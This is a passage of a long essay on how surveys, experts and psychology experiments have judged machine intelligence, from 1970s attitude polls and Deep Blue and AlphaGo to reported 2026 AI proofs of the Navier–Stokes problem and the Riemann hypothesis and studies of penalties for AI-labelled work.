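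14% of respondents agreed that "computers can think the way humans can" and 77% disagreed. But the same people gave very different answers to other questions that seem to be about the same thing. Choosing among descriptions of the computer, 60% called it a very efficient mathematical machine, 19% another appliance and 16% an intelligent machine. Only those who chose "intelligent machine" were asked how intelligent it was, and just under half of them, 7% of the whole sample, said it was more intelligent than the average person. Yet 35% agreed that computers can make some important decisions better than people, and 53% agreed that there is almost no limit to what computers can do.

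The share of Canadians who thought highly of computers' mental abilities was 7%, 14%, 16%, 35% or 53%, depending on the question. These answers don't necessarily contradict one another, because a person can think that a machine decides some things better than people do without thinking that it has a mind. But anyone who quotes one of these figures as "the share who believed in thinking machines" is in effect choosing the result, since it depends so much on which question they pick.

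The centre also ran a factor analysis on 27 questions, and its results only partly matched Lee's. It found seven factors, which together accounted for just 53% of the variation in the answers. The largest was a fear of depersonalization and loss of control, which included the beliefs that computers would cause unemployment and take over people's lives. The statement that computers think as humans do belonged to a smaller factor that the researchers named "supermachine", along with the beliefs that computers are extremely accurate and make better decisions. The statement was only weakly connected to that factor, with a loading (roughly, its correlation with the factor) of 0.27, so the factor accounted for only about 7% (0.27²) of the variation in answers to it.

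In Canada, belief in a thinking machine was associated more with confidence in its abilities than with fear of it. The people most convinced of the computer's benefits also tended to see it either as an intelligent machine or as just another appliance, and the researchers called both views unrealistic. They found no pattern they could interpret in who believed in the supermachine. Professionals and managers were less likely than blue-collar workers to call the computer intelligent (10% against 17%), which fits Lee's finding about distance from the machines, but other white-collar workers were the most likely, at 19%.

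Before the main survey, the centre held group discussions in Toronto and Montreal. Some people in Montreal called the computer "la savante" or "machine idéale", and the researchers suggested that a people used to the authority of the Pope might find such a supreme being formidable. They had spoken to only two discussion groups and five young people there, during the weeks of a political kidnapping crisis. This is weak evidence for a theory about Catholicism and computers, and the main survey did not test it.

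### "Treating everyone as a number"

Other surveys of the period focused less on whether computers think than on whether they dehumanize people. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing associations, and Time magazine sponsored a survey of American adults. Four years later David Ahl put similar statements to readers and students for Creative Computing magazine and compared his results with those from 1971. The table compares the figures Creative Computing printed for both surveys with the Canadian figures.

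| When and who | Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1971, 1,030 Canadians | Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |
| June 1971, the same Canadians | Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
| June 1971, the same Canadians | Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% | 29% |
| 1971, American adults (AFIPS/Time) | Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | 54% | 40% |
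| 1975, 300 adults in the US and Germany (Ahl) | The same | 37% | 50% |
| 1975, 543 young people in the US and Germany (Ahl) | The same | 40% | 31% |

The magazine called the fall among adults from 54% to 37% "a rather positive shift in attitude", but the two samples are too different to support that conclusion. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* reported 843 responses from two countries between February and July 1975, and about a third of the respondents had training or experience with computers. Many of the answers probably came through schools, because Creative Computing had told teachers, in a classroom exercise called *Interview*, to give each student two copies of the questionnaire, one to fill in and one for interviewing an adult. The adults in such a sample are largely the parents, neighbours and teachers of students who were taking a course about computers.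 Ahl also seems to have swapped the figures for young people and adults, since his text gives the share of young people as 36%, but the printed results list 543 of them out of 843, which is 64%.

Ahl did not ask whether computers think, but the closest statement in his survey was that computers are "a tool just like a hammer or lathe". According to the results in Creative Computing, 73% of adults and 61% of young people agreed. The statement is close to Lee's first attitude, but someone who disagreed might have meant that the computer was a mind, or only that it was a much more complicated tool. Young people were also less likely than adults to say that computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks (57% against 80%). Turing had attributed that belief to the dull machines people had grown up with, and the young people Ahl surveyed had grown up with slightly better machines.

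In 1983 Perry Morrison published a repeat of Lee's study in Australia. According to the psychologist Grant Noble, the factor that explained most of the variation was no longer the beneficial tool but a set of negative attitudes about computers taking jobs, dehumanizing people, being unreliable and having power over individual lives. Morrison took this as a sign that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study. But he surveyed students at one university, the University of New England in New South Wales, while Lee surveyed a cross-section of a whole country. The different result could come from the twenty years between the surveys, from the country, or from the students. Also, a factor that explains a lot of variation is one on which people differ, not necessarily one that most of them agree with. They would differ most if half of them were worried and half were not.

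### What computers could do, and what experts expected

Judging whether the public was wrong requires knowing what machines of the time could do. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the field in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* (Michie, 1973). He wrote that the Apollo spacecraft's onboard computer could guide it to the Moon and back because engineers had written a routine for every situation likely to arise. No machine could go to the tobacconist's and back, which was much harder because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Programs at Edinburgh could stack rings on pegs, and a robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws.

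On any ordinary reading, the 14% of Canadians who agreed that computers can think the way humans can overestimated them. The 53% who saw almost no limit to what computers can do were also wrong, if they meant the computers of 1971.

But half the Canadians made the opposite mistake, denying that computers could make even some important decisions better than people. Michie described a program called DENDRAL that worked out the structure of molecules from the masses of their fragments. For certain classes of compound, it did this better than post-doctoral chemists. This was expert work, though whether it counts as an important decision is debatable.

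Lee's own correction of the public also needed qualifying. He regretted that people did not understand "garbage in, garbage out", and he called the idea of a machine independent of human will false and dangerous. But in 1959 Arthur Samuel had described, in IBM's own research journal, a program that learned to play checkers far better than he could. Michie said the program helped discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", the popular form of Lovelace's remark.

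None of these surveys measured the superiority objection itself. Their statements about thinking were in the present tense, but the objection is about what machines can ever do. A Canadian who denied in 1971 that computers can think as humans do was right at the time, and may have expected them to do so by 2000.

Experts, however, were asked about the future. In a 1972 poll reported by Michie, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to the reading of his graph in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. About half of those who answered a further question thought the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs was negligible. Most of the rest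 called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not explain who had chosen the 67 or how, and he presented their answers as "samples of subjective opinion" because he had nothing more objective.

In April 1972, John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, wrote to Michie from Stanford University that programs more intelligent than humans in every way were probably possible. He would not give a date, writing that nobody knew how long they would take because "some fundamental discoveries have yet to be made."

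The experts who answered 20 years were wrong, since no machine in 1992 came near adult human intelligence. Those who answered 50 years were predicting such a machine for 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT could write a passable essay on most subjects, but it could not do a physical errand such as going to the tobacconist's.

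## What was said before and after machines won at chess, Go and mathematics

Michie asked his experts when a machine would reach "adult human level", a standard so vague that people can argue about whether any machine has met it. Chess and mathematics are easier to judge, because a chess match has a winner and a proof is either correct or not. People also tend to say beforehand whether a machine could win and what a win would mean, so readers can compare what they said before and after.

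### Chess

In 1958 three founders of AI research, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and machines, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. A program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, and it might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He assumed that playing chess that well requires general intelligence, much as some objectors assume that thinking requires a soul.

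The computer scientist Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the guess had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he acknowledged that his memory might be affected by hindsight.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was confident for a different reason. He knew how badly computers played. At a press conference in 1988, a reporter asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Kasparov said "no way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had trouble with one. By the end of that year, the program Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Its builders moved to IBM and made a successor, Deep Blue. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, but he lost the first game and wrote afterwards that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York 3½–2½ in May 1997.

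Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second by following possible moves and replies. It scored the positions it reached with a formula its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. It could not talk about poetry or anything else, so Hofstadter's guess was wrong.

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people commonly said it had won by brute force. That is a fair description of how it played, except that it leaves out the grandmasters' knowledge in the scoring formula. Winning this way still fulfilled the forecast that a machine would beat the champion. Kasparov at first suspected that people had helped the machine during the second game, and years later he compared it to a programmable alarm clock.

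After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, its only win of that match, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov was still a deep thinker, he said, but one could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He was later blunter, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He wanted to know how Kasparov sees a chessboard, and he learned nothing about that from Deep Blue's victory. Hofstadter had distanced himself from mainstream AI on similar grounds almost as soon as he entered the field, so he did not invent this objection to explain away the defeat.

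AI researchers had complained about such verdicts for decades. Pamela McCorduck, author of the AI history *Machines Who Think*, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The term "AI effect" originally referred to this habit of no longer counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. Psychologists later gave the same name to a laboratory finding about which traits people regard as human. Hofstadter quoted a version of Tesler's remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he also made his guess about chess.

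### Go

Sceptics and enthusiasts soon agreed that the next test was Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times reported that the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go player, thought a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best human players. He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of play.

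Go was harder for computers than chess partly because it has more possible moves. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences in chess and about 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, in Go. A formula for scoring positions is also much harder to write for Go, because a stone's value depends on the whole board.

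As programs improved, the forecasts grew shorter. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. In January 2016 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, looked at those games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1.

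AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Lee had probably judged its games against Fan Hui correctly, but they were five months old and the program had kept improving. Turing described this mistake in 1950, when he wrote that people judged all machines by the ones they had already seen.

"Brute force" was a poor description of AlphaGo. DeepMind had trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to suggest plausible moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo also searched ahead, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue because the networks guided its search. Its move 37 in the second game surprised the professional commentators. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

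Lee Sedol told reporters after his third game against AlphaGo that he had lost, but humanity had not. After the match, he still thought people could do more against AI. When he retired in 2019, he called AI an entity that could not be defeated. Others pointed out that AlphaGo could only play Go.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, the sceptics' claims before the contest were about ideas and judgement. In early 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, thought mathematics was quite safe because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* identifies the obstacle as "mathematical taste", the ability to find a new problem worth solving or to recognise that an existing framework is the wrong one.

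On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI answered that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

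The agents built on a strategy from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The force they needed was not smooth, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was "thrilled" and called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. Córdoba told Scientific American, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that they were "a little bit in shock". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denied this. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to prove a similar breakdown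 in the Euler equations, which describe fluids that flow without friction.

A sceptic could still say in September that machines finish what people have begun. The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test of that view. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Primes thin out among larger numbers, roughly as if each number x had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If π(n) is the number of primes up to n, the hypothesis amounts to

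$$\pi(n) = \sum_{x=2}^{n} \frac{1}{\ln x} + \tilde{O}(\sqrt{n})$$

The last term means that the error is never much larger than the square root of n. There are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about a million.

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In August a member of staff at Anthropic told Claude, the company's AI model, to "take a real stab" at it. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed, but improved a bound on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. In October, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that people and AI would solve it together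 around 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the proof. Many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, so he thinks they actually expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but not close to 2026. Claude put the chance of a proof at 0.05% when somebody asked it about the following 40 days.

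On 20 November Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. Turing and some of Michie's experts had expected too much of machines too soon, but the people who forecast this result thought it would take longer than it did.

Checking took a day. On 12 November, before there was a Riemann proof to check, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, had listed four questions to ask of any such proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies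 that the proof passed all four checks.

### What mathematicians said about the Riemann proof

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thought people would look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had surpassed them at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. He called it mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after a move AlphaGo played at Go. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), whose nine-year-old son was not surprised by the proof, wrote *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He was mocking "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term from 2021 which implied that language models string words together by probability without meaning anything. Some readers missed the joke and scolded him for insulting the models.

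The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the result "genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician had guided it for months. If artificial general intelligence had arrived, he argued, it would not have needed the mathematician.

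Alpöge's own account gives Claude more credit. He says that he led them to the right starting point, a simpler setting in which two different ideas combined, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with suggesting how long to make one chain of constructions in the argument, and thought that this alone would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. That sounds like the genuinely new idea Hairer had not yet seen. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and nobody else could say who thought of what, but whether the proof is correct does not depend on how the two divided the work.

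The commonest complaint was that nobody could understand the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Buzzard, whom McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke, the true length being about 60,000. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, proposed that the ideal of a mathematical proof should be something people can share and understand, and not a formal text that only a machine can check. The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to pay the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to Forshaw (2026), in *What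 does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

Younger mathematicians were already reconsidering their careers. In October 2026 three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main figures:

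- About 70% said that the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% said that it had risen.
- 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.
- 76% thought it would become harder to get a permanent post, and 7% thought it would become easier.
- If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people would be "very unhappy" and 6 would be "very happy".

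Nearly all respondents answered the questionnaire before OpenAI released hundreds of further results in October, and all answered before the Riemann proof. According to DeepTech, it began as a small questionnaire within a single department and spread from there. People who were upset may therefore have been more likely to fill it in. An Understanding AI reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* before the Navier–Stokes result and was surprised to find many of them optimistic.

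Turing expected intellectuals to cling hardest to the belief in human superiority. These young mathematicians value thinking enough to have made it their career, but most of them lowered their expectations for themselves in response to the machines' progress. Like the uneasy Americans in Lee's survey, they were distressed because they believed the machine could do the thinking. About 17% of the 268 were paying $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

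### The goalposts dispute

Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of treating a task as the mark of real intelligence until a machine does it, then choosing another. The online essay *Douglas Hofstadter* describes an extreme case, in which alien archaeologists study a future AI long after it has outdone humanity. They decide that it was only matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar, which were in its training data, and that it never showed any true intelligence. Their verdict might be correct, but it would not have helped anyone predict what the AI would do.

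Sceptics reply that they were right to change their minds about chess after Deep Blue won. Before 1997 it was reasonable to suspect that nothing could beat Kasparov without general intelligence. Deep Blue's victory meant that either it had general intelligence or chess did not require it. Since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, they concluded that chess did not require it. They make the same argument about Go and AlphaGo.

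I find this reply convincing, but it has a price.

Someone who was wrong about what chess requires, and then about Go, has less reason to trust their next claim that a task needs a whole human mind.

The reply is also harder to use for mathematics, because Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played one game, while Claude is a general-purpose model. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), written two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, describes its author's use of AI to prove theorems, create software, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. Hofstadter was wrong about the program that would beat Kasparov, but his description partly fits the kind of system that proved the Riemann hypothesis, since chatbots will also talk about poetry. This doesn't show that the proof required general intelligence, because somebody might yet build a narrow program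 that does equally well.

The charge that sceptics moved the goalposts is unfair when it treats them all as one person. AI's own founders treated chess as so important, and Davis never accepted Hofstadter's guess, so he had nothing to take back in 1997. Supporting the charge requires showing that the same person set one standard before a machine met it and a different one afterwards.

A workable rule is that people who change their criterion are revising it honestly if they admit the old one was wrong and, before the next result, name a new one that a machine could meet. They are being evasive if they name new criteria only after each success, or if they present as a prediction a claim that no result could contradict.

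Go was clearly a fair successor to chess, because people named it nineteen years before AlphaGo won. The demand for understanding also largely predates machines' success in mathematics. Mathematicians complained in 1976 that a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, gave them no insight. McBurnett recounts that in the summer of 2026 Tao urged mathematicians to care less about being first to solve a problem and more about digesting proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) made a similar case in *Mathematics of the Future* on 5 October, six weeks before the Riemann proof, and admitted that their profession would have to give up an "ownership culture" built on priority and publications. De Toffoli and Duede wrote after the proof but appealed to an old value, which a machine could satisfy by writing a proof that people can follow.

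A machine could also meet Marcus's criterion, that it should manage without an expert to guide it. Machines had already met it to some extent, since most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. None of those problems was as famous as Riemann's, so the remaining test is whether a machine can solve a problem that famous without a mathematician guiding it.

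Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, describes mathematics as "by definition a human practice", which excludes machines whatever they prove. This resembles the view that only a believer can preach. The definition may be a good reason to keep paying and teaching human mathematicians, as Aougab wants, but it can't be used to predict which theorems machines will prove.

Enthusiasts should also name their criteria before the result. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. People did name this criterion well before the result, but Newell, Shaw and Simon had also named chess in advance, and chess turned out to mean much less than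 they thought. The proof alone does not confirm Yudkowsky's separate forecast that the methods will generalise.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson named the next test as P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within a week, prediction markets' estimate of the chance of an answer before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considered an overreaction.

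## Experiments on how people redraw the line between humans and machines

The remarks about chess and the Riemann hypothesis came from people who chose to speak, and nobody can find out what they would have said if the machine had lost. In an experiment, researchers avoid both problems by deciding at random who hears about a machine's success. If the groups then answer differently, the news is the likely cause.

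### Santoro and Monin's "AI effect"

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists who worked together at Stanford University, noticed that discussions of AlphaGo's victories tended to turn to what AI could not yet do. According to social identity theory, people define the group they belong to by contrast with other groups. Santoro and Monin suspected that AI had become such a group, and that people would change their idea of what makes someone human as machines improved. They tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants and published the results in 2023.

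The researchers first sorted 20 human attributes into two lists (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). The attributes people share with AI included computation, language, logic, memory and recognizing faces. The attributes distinctive of humans were having culture, beliefs, desires, relationships, a personality and a sense of humor, being moral and spiritual, and feeling happiness and love. To check the sorting, the researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The respondents rated humans slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones.

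Even a small lead for humans in computation is strange, because pocket calculators overtook people decades ago. If the respondents were judging skill, they were wrong about arithmetic. They may instead have been judging whether a machine really computes if it carries out the steps without understanding them.

In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as morality and relationships. They did not give lower ratings to the shared attributes, such as logic, although the researchers had expected them to.

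Santoro and Monin ran three more experiments to test rival explanations. People might react this way whenever they think of something nonhuman in human terms, or they might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. The researchers also tried telling people that AI was improving, without giving them an article. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes rose in importance every time.

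The rise may have been small. An experiment with about 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists call a small effect. The participants gave their ratings right after reading, so the experiments do not show how long the change lasted.

Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from the older habit of no longer counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. Their participants considered logic and language as important to being human as before, but now ranked love and morality above them. Someone can do that while accepting that machines reason well. Sceptics in Turing's day also said that no machine would ever have humor, morality or love. They were predicting what machines would be able to do, whereas Santoro and Monin's participants were judging what matters about being human, so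 no machine's performance can show that the participants were wrong.

The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. In an account for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by them. The nearest follow-up had mixed results. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked 133 people to rate their own ability to act and to feel, and how unique these abilities are to humans, before and after seeing a chatbot's answers. Afterwards, people rated their own abilities higher but considered them less unique to humans.

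The two results are compatible, because a trait such as having a heartbeat can be essential to people without being unique to them. But if people were only trying to keep humans distinct from machines, they should not have become more willing to think that machines might share human traits. The study is small, and people who answer the same questions twice may change their answers for reasons unrelated to what they read in between.

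### Where people place machines on thinking and feeling

Santoro and Monin's two lists resemble a division that psychologists had already found in mind perception, or how people judge other minds. In 2007 Heather Gray and colleagues published a survey in which people saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and judged what each was capable of. Two separate scales accounted for most of the answers. One was agency, which covers planning and acting, and the other was experience, which covers sensations and feelings. People placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but roughly level with a dead person on experience, as Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) recount in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*.

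Ladak and colleagues repeated the exercise with present-day machines. They asked 975 Americans to each rate 13 entities, from a set of 26 that included 14 AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. To measure agency, they asked how far each entity could plan and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. The AI systems' average scores ranged from 22 for a robot puppy called Jennie to 39 for Cicero, a program that negotiates with human players in the board game Diplomacy. An adult human scored 94. To measure experience, they asked about pain and pleasure. The AI systems scored between 5 (a robot vacuum cleaner) and 17 (Jennie), compared with 97 for an adult human. Even Jennie scored far below an ant, and the difference between ChatGPT and a rock was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

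One of the 14 systems was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Participants read that it plays chess and Go better than the best human players, but they still rated it as having less agency than an ant. That rating is not necessarily a mistake, because an ant has aims of its own and AlphaZero only plays the game that somebody sets up for it. So a low agency score cannot be taken as doubt about what a machine can do.

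The wording of the question matters here, as it did in the Canadian survey of 1971. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on a dimension called Thinking, but below adults. They rated it below everything except robots on Experience. In both recent studies, people credited ChatGPT with almost no feeling.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also distinguish crediting a chatbot with experience from crediting it with intelligence. A person can therefore change their mind about one but not the other. The superiority objection concerns intelligence, while the soul objection is closer to experience, although feeling and having a soul are different things. One would therefore expect machines' successes to weaken the soul objection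 less.

### The same work under a different name

People who think a machine doesn't feel or mean anything may value its work less, even when they can find no fault in it. Researchers test this by presenting the same work to everyone and changing only who or what they say made it.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on how people rate writing when they are told AI produced it. The experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024 with about 27,000 participants, and most of the samples were poems and stories by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers, chosen at random, that AI had written the piece, and told others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing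 the narrator's point of view, giving the AI human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. It also appeared when the stories were prizewinners by human writers.

The penalty extends beyond fiction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made. It also cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which telling people that somebody had used AI lowered their trust. But in a study of Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people, an AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and machine writing.

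Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty. They had Anthropic's model Claude write two stories of about 200 words and gave each reader one of them, with a line naming either "J. Taylor" or Claude as the author, or with no author at all. The 254 readers whose answers they analysed gave these average ratings out of 7, combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story:

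| Author line | Average rating | Typical guess at writing time |
|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor, a human writer | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| Claude, an AI system | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The label changed people's idea of how much work had gone into the story far more than it changed their opinion of the story. But the study does not contradict Raj and colleagues. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3 points here, and the observed gap between the human and AI labels was 0.2 points. With about 80 readers in each of those two groups, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 0.4 points either way, so the result is compatible with a penalty of the usual size or with none.

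In all these experiments, the readers who gave lower ratings saw the same words or pictures as the others, so they were judging the maker, or what they assumed about the maker, as well as the work. This is sometimes reasonable. Most people value a letter of condolence less once they learn that nobody felt sorry while writing it. A label on factual writing may also be useful evidence, because readers who cannot check a news story have to rely on what they know about its source. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that such labels make people think content is less accurate but have limited effects otherwise. Lower ratings for a poem's originality are harder to defend on these grounds, because readers can see the whole poem.

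As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, label experiments usually keep the real maker the same, so they cannot show whether people's work is better than machines'. Testing that requires hiding the label and varying the maker.

Porter and Machery had people read five poems by human poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of other poets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human*. The 230 people who read the poems without knowing who had written them rated the machine's poems 5.30 out of 7 and the human ones 4.18. They identified the author correctly 47% of the time, slightly below chance. Other participants read all ten poems with a label, and those who believed a poet had written them rated them 0.81 points higher than those who believed an AI program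 had.

Jefferson's remark about the sonnet and the pastor's remark about soulless sermons can both be read to mean that only a being with feelings can produce work that moves people. That claim was false for these ten poems and these readers. Critics might have ranked the poems differently, and ordinary readers may prefer verse that is easy to follow. But the claim is about what moves an audience, so it has to be tested on audiences.

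The larger part of Chen's paper suggests why people might not notice such failures. In 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers which ones people had made and which one they liked best. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 9,152 readers. Readers judged their own favourite to be human work 77% of the time, while other readers said this of the same pictures 55% of the time. The pattern was just as strong for favourites that AI had made.

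Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made work as their favourite, and 80% of them believed a person had made it.

This pattern may arise because people choose a favourite from the pictures they already believe are human work, or because they reason that a picture that moves them must have a human maker. The data cannot separate the two explanations, and the readers of one blog are not typical of the public. But if people do reason in the second way, they can keep believing that machines cannot make moving art, because they credit the machine-made pictures they love to people and so seldom recognise a counterexample.

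### Reactions to a machine's mistake

A machine's mistakes help sceptics, because people readily notice and remember them. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to rely on a program even when it does well. In their review of earlier research, Chen and colleagues write that people welcome advice from algorithms in some fields, resist it for tasks they see as subjective, and quickly abandon algorithms after seeing them err.

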